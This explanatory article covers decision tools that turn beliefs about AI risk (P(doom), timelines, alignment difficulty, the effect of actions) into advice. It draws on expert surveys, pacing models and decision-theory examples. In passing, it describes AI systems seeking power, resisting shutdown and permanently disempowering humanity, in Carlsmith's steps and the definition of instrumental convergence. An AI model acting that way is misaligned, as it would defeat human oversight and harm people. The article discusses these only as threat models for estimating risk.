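# Decision tools that turn beliefs about AI risk into recommended actions

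## What turns a belief about AI risk into advice?

Decision tools for AI risk are quizzes, tables, calculators and economic models that turn a person's beliefs about AI risk into advice on what to do. The beliefs concern how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it might come and what would make it less likely. The advice may be a list of charities, a research field to enter, a share of national income to spend on safety, or a date for launching a powerful system. The belief people most often express as a number is P(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Definitions vary, so a figure means little unless the person giving it says which catastrophes it covers.

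An estimate of AI risk doesn't by itself determine what someone should do. Of two people who both put the risk at 10%, one may leave a job to work on AI safety while the other carries on as before, and neither is necessarily making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows why with a simpler problem. A walker who thinks the chance of rain is 60% is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker values staying dry with the umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0, and staying dry without it at 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking it yields 4 and leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The chance of rain and the ranking of the outcomes are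 the same in both cases, but the recommendation changes because the gaps between the values are different.

### The five parts

A tool needs beliefs, values, a set of possible actions, the effect of each action and a decision rule before it can recommend anything. Users rarely supply all five, so the tool's builder fills in the rest.

The tools take in beliefs as credences, which are degrees of confidence expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. A credence need not be based on an observed frequency, so people can assign one to an AI catastrophe even though there are no past cases to count.

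Values are numbers for how good or bad each outcome would be. As the umbrella example shows, ranking the outcomes isn't enough. A user who is sure that extinction is worse than a deep recession still has to decide how much worse.

Doyle and Thomason (1999) define a decision as a choice from some set of alternative actions. A tool can recommend only the actions in its option set, even if a better one exists outside it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, leaves political giving out of its donation tool because its legal status as a charity requires it to. The tool therefore recommends splitting a donation among charitable funds, even to a donor convinced that elections will decide AI policy.

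The effect of an action is how much it changes the probability or size of an outcome, compared with not taking it. People who quote P(doom) often leave this out. If nobody can reduce a risk, there is no reason to spend money on trying to reduce it, even if the risk is large.

The decision rule turns all of this into a choice. The usual one is to pick the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an action A with possible outcomes o:

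EV(A) = Σ P(o given A) × V(o)

V(o) is the value of outcome o, and P(o given A) is the probability of o if the person takes action A. The formula accounts for the action's effect through P(o given A), since that effect is the difference between the outcome probabilities with A and without it.

### A worked example

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. The units could be lives, money or anything else, as long as all losses are measured in the same ones. Some action would cause a loss of 10 units and remove a share r of the risk. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe if nobody takes the action.

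- Expected loss without the action: p × 1,000
- Expected loss with the action: p × (1 − r) × 1,000 + 10

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that acting is better when p × r × 1,000 is greater than 10. A switching point is the value of an input at which the recommended action changes. For p, it is 10 ÷ (r × 1,000), where the two sides are equal.

| Share of the risk removed (r) | Switching point for p | Net gain from acting if p = 10% |
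|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | +40 |
| 20% | 5% | +10 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 5% | 20% | −5 |
| 1% | 100% | −9 |

With the same belief, p = 10%, a user should act if the action removes 20% of the risk but not if it removes 5%. In the bottom row, even a user who was certain of catastrophe would only break even by acting.

Values move the switching point just as easily. A user who counts the loss of future generations might put the catastrophe at 10,000 units, and every switching point in the table then falls to a tenth of its earlier value. At r = 5%, the switching point drops from 20% to 2%, so the user with p = 10% should act after all.

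The choice of decision rule can also reverse the result. Someone who considered only the worst possible outcome would compare a loss of 1,010 with the action (the catastrophe happens anyway and the 10 units are gone) to a loss of 1,000 without it, and would reject the action at every p unless r were 100%. Few people would want that rule here. Other rules, such as minimizing the largest possible regret, become more attractive when people cannot agree on the probabilities at all.

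Medical researchers worked out the same arithmetic decades ago for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets the switching point at the harm of the treatment divided by the product of the loss from the disease and the share of the risk that the treatment removes. If the harm is 10, the loss is 1,000 and the treatment removes 20% of the risk, the switching point is again 5%. The formula also includes a multiplier for the patient's preferences, so doubling the weight a patient gives to the harms of treatment doubles the switching point.

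Pauker and Kassirer had already shown how adding an option changes such a calculation, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). When the doctor can also order a test, there are two switching points instead of one. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower point, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between, where the test is worth its risks.

Doctors have not adopted the method as its inventors hoped. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the calculated thresholds have tended to look implausibly far from the ones clinicians act on. They attribute part of the gap to people not maximising expected value and part to analysts misapplying the model. When doctors define a disease by the event that the treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, the analyst can count that event twice, in both the probability and the loss. Someone would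 make the same mistake by lowering P(doom) because some catastrophes would be mild, then multiplying it by a loss averaged over mild and severe catastrophes.

### Four kinds of tool

Quizzes and lookup tables match a person's answers or beliefs to a stored recommendation. SoGive, which advises donors, has an online quiz. Sanjay (2025) describes it in *SoGive's tools for setting philanthropy strategy* as a few questions to help donors select worldviews for their giving. A worldview is a bundle of factual beliefs, values and attitudes to risk that a tool treats as one unit. With a lookup table, a researcher choosing what to work on finds the row that fits their beliefs and reads off the priority.

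Portfolio allocators divide a budget among several options. Rethink Priorities' *Donor Compass*, launched in 2026, turns a donor's values into a distribution across funds. The Portfolio Builder, also from Rethink Priorities, serves organisations as well as individuals, and can also value a portfolio that the user specifies.

An optimisation model is a set of equations that an analyst solves to find the best level of some quantity. The economist Charles Jones built one in 2025 to work out how much a society should spend on reducing AI risk, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom built one in 2026 to work out when to launch a superintelligent system. Governments are the natural audience for both kinds of model, and laboratories are also a natural audience for models of timing.

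The remaining kind is a rule of the form "if this is observed, do that". A laboratory might commit to halting a release if a test finds that its model can help build a weapon, or a government might attach a legal duty to the same finding. The doctor's threshold is also such a rule, because it tells the doctor to treat if the probability of disease is above the switching point. These rules look simpler than the other tools because whoever picked the trigger has already weighed, at least roughly, how likely and how large the harm is and how much good the response would do, and the person who later applies the rule sees only the trigger.

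### Where the method comes from

These tools descend from decision analysis, a discipline that took shape in the United States in the 1960s. Howard Raiffa, one of its founders, taught statistics. In his memoir *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002) recalls coming to feel that the standard material, which relied on long-run frequencies, was not so much wrong as "largely irrelevant for decisional purposes". Managers had to choose under uncertainties for which no sample existed. At Harvard, Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed the approach of asking people who knew the business for their own probabilities and calculating with those. Colleagues in statistics had fiercely opposed using such judgments.

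Raiffa, Schlaifer and their students collected these judgments from design engineers and marketing specialists, many at DuPont and Ford, and found the experts too sure of themselves. Ranges that should have contained the true answer half the time contained it about a third of the time. Raiffa remembers the statistician Jimmy Savage replying "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void" to the complaint that it was wrong to build logic on such poor data.

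Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, came up with the name "decision analysis" independently and published it in 1966. *Engineering good decisions*, a memorial article from his department, Stanford MS&E, traces the name to a seminar he gave for General Electric executives. One of them asked whether the theory could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard said "Of course", then spent the night wondering how. He too held that a probability describes a person's state of knowledge. Without that view, an analyst could not assign a probability to an event that has never happened.

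Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis, defined it in 1968 as a method for prescribing an action "consistent with personal basic judgments and preferences", a definition quoted in the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*. This is a fairly modest aim, because advice can be consistent with a person's judgments and still be bad if those judgments are bad. The founders also thought that calculation was the smaller part of the work. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, complain that people mistake decision trees, the branching diagrams of choices and chances, for the discipline itself, which is "like confusing surgery with the scalpel". They write that most of the effort goes into finding the right problem and interpreting the results. Raiffa later admitted that his 1968 book had neglected this work and had hardly touched on how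 to specify objectives or generate alternatives, which are the values and option set described above.

Twenty years after that book, Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis: Practice and Promise*, conceded that the method was still not commonplace, even for very important decisions. In *The Foundations of Decision Analysis Revisited*, Howard (2007) attributed the limit to people's willingness to use reason, not to any shortcoming in the field. That seems too generous to the field, because in the medical case Djulbegovic and colleagues found that some of the problems came from the models, which counted outcomes twice or left out the patient's preferences.

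### The case for writing the model down

According to Rethink Priorities, someone who allocates money across causes without a model has to keep moral weights, attitudes to risk, empirical estimates and a way of combining them in their head at once, and apply them evenly to every option. The organisation argues that nobody manages this, and that people instead rely on whatever considerations are most salient, which makes the result opaque even to them. Writing the assumptions down lets people question them, for example by asking how far the allocation shifts if the donor gives the far future less weight.

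The 1,000-unit example shows how the formula is useful. Suppose someone who has never seen it feels that a 10% risk is clearly high enough to justify the action. Given a loss of 1,000 units and the expected-value rule, that person is assuming that the action removes more than a tenth of the risk, and may never have considered whether it does. Or suppose two people both put p at 10% but disagree about acting, because one thinks r is 20% and the other thinks it is 5%. Arguing about P(doom) would not resolve their disagreement. With the formula, they can see that they disagree about r and look for evidence on that.

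None of this shows that explicit models give better advice. Rethink Priorities grants that models miss things that matter, but argues that there is little reason to think the models in people's heads do any better. That comparison is reasonable, but a percentage on a screen is easier to mistake for a finding than an unstated judgment is. The argument also depends on the user being able to see and change the assumptions. If a builder fixes r at 20% and asks the user only for p, then r is as well hidden as it would be in somebody's head, and the user has less reason to suspect it is there. So the case for explicit modelling has to be tested for each tool, by checking whether users can see and change the assumptions that determine its advice.

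## Which beliefs must the user supply, and how well can they be known?

In the worked example above, the decision depended on the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the share of that risk the action removes. A tool for AI risk therefore needs at least these two beliefs, and most need more. Besides P(doom), the user may have to say when powerful AI will arrive (their timelines), how hard it will be to make it pursue the goals its developers intend (the difficulty of alignment), whether companies and governments could agree to restrain themselves, and how much a particular action would change the outcome. Researchers have surveyed experts repeatedly on P(doom) and timelines. They have far less data on the effect of particular actions, which the recommendation depends on most directly.

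### What a P(doom) figure covers

Some people use P(doom) for extinction alone. Others include a permanent loss of human control or the death of a large part of humanity, and many don't specify a date. Even when the definition looks settled, answers depend on how the question is worded. The largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. The median probability that AI advances would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. When the question named human inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10%, even though the second event is a special case of the first and so cannot be more likely.

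The best current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier exercise in which the institute brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about AI risk.

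| Who answered | What counts as the event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Concerned" group, adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 20% |
| "Sceptical" group, adversarial collaboration | The same | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Median LEAP expert, if AI progress is rapid | AI-related deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 10% |
| Median LEAP expert, if AI progress is slow | The same | 2100 | 2% |
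| Median LEAP expert, no scenario given | An AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |

Other studies set the threshold for "catastrophe" somewhere in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years, where a catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. LEAP's question specified roughly 800 times as many deaths. A donor who entered 10% in a tool's field for extinction risk would be using an estimate for a much less severe outcome.

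### The effect of the action

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, objects to treating P(doom) as a fixed property of the technology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls people who imagined that building AI was like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", and replies that people can change the size of the risk by what they do. Amodei has an obvious interest in that view, but a decision tool has to share it. The quantity the tool needs is a difference:

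Δ = P(catastrophe without the action) − P(catastrophe with the action)

In the earlier example, Δ was p × r. Nobody can recover it from a stated P(doom), which is an average over the futures a person thinks possible, including those in which somebody takes the action. If q is the probability that the action happens anyway, then:

P(doom) = q × P(catastrophe with the action) + (1 − q) × P(catastrophe without it)

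Take two people who both put P(doom) at 10% and both think it 80% likely that governments will regulate AI strictly.

| | P(catastrophe) with regulation | P(catastrophe) without it | P(doom) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5% | 30% | 10% | 25 points |
| Second person | 9.9% | 10.4% | 10% | 0.5 points |

If a catastrophe costs 1,000 units, regulation is worth 250 units to the first person and 5 to the second. If regulation costs 10 units, the first person should support it and the second should oppose it. A tool that asked only for P(doom) would give them the same advice.

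Experts seem to account for society's response in their risk estimates. The median LEAP expert gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panellists explained their answers on catastrophe by writing that they expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules before a tenth of humanity had died. Anyone who treats such a risk estimate as the risk if nobody acts, and then subtracts the benefit of regulation, counts the regulation twice.

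Asking for a probability under two scenarios comes closer to giving the effect of an action, but still does not give it. The panel's estimates were 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress, but slowing AI down would not necessarily remove 8 percentage points of risk. Progress might be slow because the technology proved difficult, and the risk then could differ from the risk if governments held it back and a rival kept going. Comparing scenarios can also make a helpful action look harmful. Governments are more likely to impose emergency rules when things are already going badly, so catastrophes could be more common in futures with such rules even if the rules help, just as people in hospital are more likely to die than people at home.

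Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. If a forecaster puts the risk at 4% with a treaty and 9% without one, nobody can score both estimates, because only one of the two conditions will occur. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. A user can therefore get a good estimate of whether a law will pass more easily than one of what difference it would make.

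### A delay of six weeks, or of two to three days

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the delay was mainly to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. He calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

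The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and says this is probably a slight underestimate.

The model traces a feedback loop. In the version that the group introduced in *AI Futures Model* (2025), an AI system's capability depends on its effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. More capable systems raise research effort R, the product of skill at choosing experiments and the rate at which researchers can run them. Research effort then raises software efficiency S:

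dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × R

The parameter β sets how much harder further progress becomes as the software improves. The analyst estimates a policy's effect by comparing when AI reaches a milestone with and without the policy. Because the parameters are uncertain, the result is a wide distribution of delays, and the published figure is its median.

The six-week postponement delays progress by only a few days because Anthropic put off one training run but continued its research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives a similar explanation for the limited effect of another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period before a company may use a new model for its own AI research. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect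 of a more direct restriction, a 15% cap on the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining postponed once by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
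| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

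All of these figures come from members of the AI Futures Project or people using its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, built an alternative with 8.

The user must also convert a delay in days into a Δ. Suppose a user believes that slowing AI by a year would lower the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, and that each day of delay contributes equally. A delay of 2.5 days then lowers the risk by about 0.02 points. But Anthropic's stated aim was to make its model safer and harder to steal, and the estimate of 2 to 3 days doesn't include that benefit. If the better security and alignment lowered the risk by even 0.5 points, that would be some 25 times the reduction from the delay. The pause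 also affects the company differently, since it may fall six weeks behind its competitors even if AI worldwide is delayed by three days. So Lifland's estimate is good evidence that the pause does little to postpone dangerous AI, but weak evidence on whether Anthropic was right to pause.

### Timelines, alignment and coordination

Timelines affect which actions a tool should recommend because actions take time to work. Training doctoral students is a poor response to a danger expected in three years but may be a good one to a danger expected in thirty. In April and May 2026, LEAP's organisers asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined strictly as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research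 Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median expert forecast of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

A user who copied "2050" into a calculator would probably be entering too early a date. That date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. If one person held all of these beliefs, their chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it would pass 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

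In METR's simpler model, by contrast, AI automates more than 99% of AI research in late 2032. Automating one field is easier than outperforming professionals in all of them, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole 18-year gap. Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. Still, experts who had also answered nine months earlier raised their expected rating of AI's impact in 2040 by only 0.20 on a ten-level scale.

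No comparable benchmark would settle how difficult alignment is, and informed people start from opposite assumptions. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, and thinks many years of slowdown are needed.

That belief largely determines how much coordination the user must think feasible. If one extra year of safety work would do, a US slowdown might be enough. If it would take ten, the US would lose its lead over China long before the work was finished, and Lifland concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more hopeful about what the US can do alone, because the US has about nine times China's computing power for AI. Parrack adds that this argument could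 fail if China pooled its computing power when US companies could not, or if export controls failed.

Even forecasts of simple government actions depend on the exact wording of the question. On June 12, 2026, just after LEAP's panellists had forecast when a government would restrict a release, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as restricting a release because Anthropic had already released the models, but a user who wanted to know whether governments are willing to intervene would surely count it.

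### How far apart the experts are

In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's estimate of the risk was more than 160 times the sceptical group's. If the loss is 1,000 units, as before, and an action costs 10 and removes a fifth of the risk, the concerned group should act, because the expected benefit is 0.20 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40. The sceptical group should not act even if the action removed the whole risk, because the expected benefit would be only 0.0012 × 1,000 = 1.2. The choice of which group to believe matters more than any plausible error in the cost estimate.

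The split already appeared in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, where superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%. The participants' background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of them exactly 5%, which may have pulled some answers towards 5%.

Choosing one expert to trust would remove only part of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. A tool that accepts only one number from one expert therefore leaves out both sources of variation.

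Surveys can also misreport what people believe. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its account of one result in *Introducing LEAP* after publication. It had asked panellists to predict how their fellow panellists would later classify the speed of AI progress, but had presented the answers as the probability of each speed. A panellist who sees a 25% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" thinks rapid progress 25% likely and answers 25%. But a panellist who is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" also answers 25%, without thinking rapid progress 25% likely.

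The best evidence suggests that experts disagree mainly because of their beliefs about how AI will develop, and less because of their values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that the conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs. Most of the disagreement came from causal claims and forecasts. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

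Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and the reasons they give in public may not be why they hold their views. The method also requires reconstructing much of their reasoning, since 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. But the adversarial collaboration reached a similar diagnosis using a very different method, in which participants spent months trying to find the source of their disagreement.

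Questions about values therefore won't separate optimists from pessimists. A tool's builder has to ask users about mechanisms, such as whether a dangerous system would show warning signs before it did irreversible harm. People often leave such beliefs unspoken. The podcast's guests left about a third of their causal claims implicit, compared with a tenth of their factual claims, though they left value judgments and definitions implicit even more often.

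Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that some of the gap comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments about AI risk. Respondents fell into two camps, seeing AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being shut down, and the least concerned experts tended to know the fewest such concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek out the arguments. The adversarial collaboration supports the second explanation, since its sceptics spent months with the arguments and barely changed their views.

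### Building a probability from parts

Someone with no settled P(doom) can try to build one from smaller judgments. In the best-known attempt, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
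|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
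| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%. Because the estimate is split into steps, a critic who disagrees with one step can change its probability and recalculate the total. For example, someone who changes only the third step's probability, to 80%, gets a total just over 10%.

The multiplication is exact only if the user really does give each answer on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. It is easier to consider each step on its own, and the result can then be badly wrong. Suppose a user gives three steps a probability of 50% each. Treated as independent, they have a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. But suppose the user's doubt about all three comes from a single source: alignment is either hard or easy, with equal odds, and each step has a probability of 80% if it is hard and 20% if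 it is easy. Each step still has an overall probability of 50%, yet the chance of all three is:

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%

Treating the steps as independent halves the risk. With more steps the distortion grows: for four, the figures are 6% and 21%.

Dependence between steps can also make their combined probability lower than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest. Suppose the first step is a serious AI accident and the second is a failure by governments to respond, again with a 50% chance each. If governments fail to respond 20% of the time after an accident and 80% of the time without one, the chance of both steps is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, compared with 25% if the steps were independent. Splitting a risk into many steps therefore does not consistently bias the estimate upwards or downwards.

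The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project tried to draw such links. In their 2022 report, Sam Clarke, Ben Cottier and colleagues mapped the debate, using boxes for disputed claims and arrows to show which claims affect others. For example, a belief about whether AI will improve in sudden jumps affects both whether one developer could gain a decisive lead and whether people would have time to correct mistakes. A user who changes that belief changes both branches together, which a plain list of steps does not allow.

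This approach requires a much longer questionnaire. If a claim depends on five others, each true or false, a full specification needs 32 probabilities for that claim, one for each combination. The project made much more progress on mapping how claims depend on each other than on estimating the probabilities. It is more useful for finding where people disagree than for producing a P(doom).

### Whether the numbers should guide policy

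In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base action on these estimates. They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but no comparable cases exist for AI causing human extinction. The second is to derive it from a well-tested theory, as physicists sometimes can, but nobody has such a theory of AI catastrophe. The third is personal judgment, which in their view looks rigorous only because it is expressed as a number.

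Some forecasters can point to a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record on ordinary questions is little evidence of accuracy on rare events, where even large errors hardly affect the score. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters whose true probability is 0.1%. There is a 90% chance that none of them happens. If the forecaster were right, there would still be a 37% chance of that result, so it would be weak evidence of the tenfold error. With the loss and cost used earlier, that error would be enough to reverse many decisions.

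The usual reply is that a decision implies a judgment about the number even if nobody states one. Suppose a measure costs 10 units and a catastrophe would cost 1,000. A government that rejects the measure is acting as though the measure would lower the risk of catastrophe by less than 1 percentage point, and a government that adopts it is acting as though the reduction is at least that large.

The reply is sound, but the government's choice doesn't reveal its P(doom). The choice implies only a limit on Δ, so a government may reject the measure because it thinks the risk is small or because it thinks the measure would not work. Even that limit follows only if the government is maximising expected value, and there are methods for choosing without agreed probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a reason for treating action and inaction differently. They argue that a liberal state owes the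 people it restricts a justification they can examine, which somebody else's hunch does not provide.

Their argument shows that an expert's 10% is not a measurement and that nobody else is obliged to accept it. This is no reason to think the true risk is low, since an unreliable estimate can be wrong in either direction. Donors can still use probabilities, because they spend their own money and may act on their own judgment. A legislature that cites a P(doom), however, is asking other people to accept burdens because of it.

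## How do quizzes and lookup tables match a worldview to priorities?

In the simplest tools, users pick a category such as "short timelines", so they don't have to put a probability on something they can't measure. But the builder has to decide in advance which beliefs go together and which actions to recommend for each group, and users can't easily check either decision.

### The Longterm Wiki's table

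The Longterm Wiki, a website about AI and the long-term future, has a page called "Worldview-Intervention Mapping" that works this way. It divides each of three beliefs, including timelines and the difficulty of alignment, into three levels, then reduces the 27 possible combinations to four named clusters. A table of multipliers then rates nine interventions, including safety standards for AI laboratories, compute governance (controls on the chips and data centres that AI needs) and a pause in development.

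Ozzie Gooen, who founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), built the wiki as an experiment. Language models, chiefly Anthropic's Claude, wrote all of it. Gooen wanted it to reflect roughly the median opinion of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and longtermism, an overlapping movement that also gives great weight to the far future. He also wanted it to include many numerical estimates and models. He warned readers that the models vary in quality and that a percentage or grade without a citation may well be Claude's guess. A basic page cost about $3 to $6 to produce.

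The mapping page shows no derivation for its multipliers, so they are best read as guesses of this kind. They help show how a lookup table behaves, but they are not evidence that one intervention is better than another. Gooen suggested that people might use the wiki by asking their own language model to summarise it, and a summary could easily repeat a multiplier without the warning or any mention of where the number came from.

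The table may have no maintainer. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen announced that he was leaving for Google DeepMind and that QURI would have no full-time staff. The post lists three software projects that will keep running and two that will close, but the wiki is in neither group. A table that sorts people by timelines goes out of date quickly because slow interventions lose value as the predicted date approaches.

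### A user who is torn between two clusters

Suppose a user gives 50% credence to the worldview "short timelines, hard alignment" and 50% to "long timelines, tractable alignment". The natural way to use the table is to weight each multiplier by the credence in its worldview:

score = c × m₁ + (1 − c) × m₂

Here c is the credence in the first worldview, and m₁ and m₂ are the intervention's multipliers in the two worldviews. For a user with c = 50%, lab safety standards score 5, compute governance 4.5 and pausing 4, even though lab safety standards don't rank first under either worldview. If a tool assigned this user to a single cluster and returned that cluster's top priority, it would not recommend the intervention that scores best on the user's beliefs.

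An invented example with rounder numbers shows how this happens.

| Option | Multiplier in worldview 1 | Multiplier in worldview 2 | Score at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

A user sorted into worldview 1 would choose A, and one sorted into worldview 2 would choose B. Option C ranks second under both worldviews, but it is the best choice for anyone whose credence in worldview 1 is between 25% and about 71%. Sorting users into clusters therefore gives everyone in that range the wrong answer. These users are the least sure of their worldview, so they are probably the most likely to consult a tool.

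The weighted average also implicitly assumes that a multiplier of 5 means the same amount of good in both columns, which may not be true. If the multipliers compare each intervention with a typical one in the same worldview, and a typical intervention does three times as much good in worldview 1 as in worldview 2, then the first column has to be tripled before averaging. Option A now scores (27 + 1) ÷ 2 = 14 and option C scores (21 + 6) ÷ 2 = 13.5, so A wins. The wiki doesn't show how its multipliers were calculated, so a user can't tell whether the columns share a unit, and whether lab standards rank first depends on that. The same table can also be used without credences, by comparing regrets.

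### What the clusters throw away

Users lose information twice before they reach the table, first when they choose a level. If "short" means that AGI is more likely than not within ten years, someone who puts the chance at 51% gets the same label as someone at 95%, but a different label from someone at 49%. Users lose more information when 27 combinations are reduced to four clusters. The label "short timelines, hard alignment" specifies only two of the three beliefs, so it covers three combinations. Four labels of that kind would cover at most 12 of the 27. People with any of the other 15 combinations, including everyone in the middle on timelines or alignment, would have to be assigned to the nearest cluster.

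Rounding a user's answers to the nearest worldview does no harm if everyone grouped under that worldview would get the same advice anyway. Whether they would depends on which beliefs the grouping ignores. For example, someone who thinks alignment is hard and timelines are short might favour a pause if they think governments can agree on one, and technical research if they don't. A group that combines both kinds of user can't give good advice to both.

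There is still a reasonable case for clusters. Filling in 27 columns for nine interventions would take 243 multipliers, and nobody has the evidence for that. Four columns need only 36. A builder who is guessing might prefer the smaller number because a reader can look over 36 guesses, but nobody will check 243. Beliefs also tend to come in bundles, so hardly anyone may hold some of the 27 combinations. A survey could show which combinations people hold, but the wiki's clusters aren't based on one.

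### The coherence check

The mapping page includes a "coherence check", which is supposed to alert users whose work contradicts their beliefs. For example, someone who expects powerful AI within three years but is starting a ten-year research programme ought to have an explanation. The check has some appeal because people take jobs for many reasons, and few later ask whether the job still fits what they think.

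However, the check can't establish a contradiction, because it compares a person's work with a table that contains beliefs the person never expressed. For example, someone who believes in short timelines and hard alignment may not work on a pause because they think it would fail or put a less careful developer ahead. The table's users aren't asked what they believe about the effects of an action. A reported conflict within a user's own views may therefore only be a disagreement between the user and Claude.

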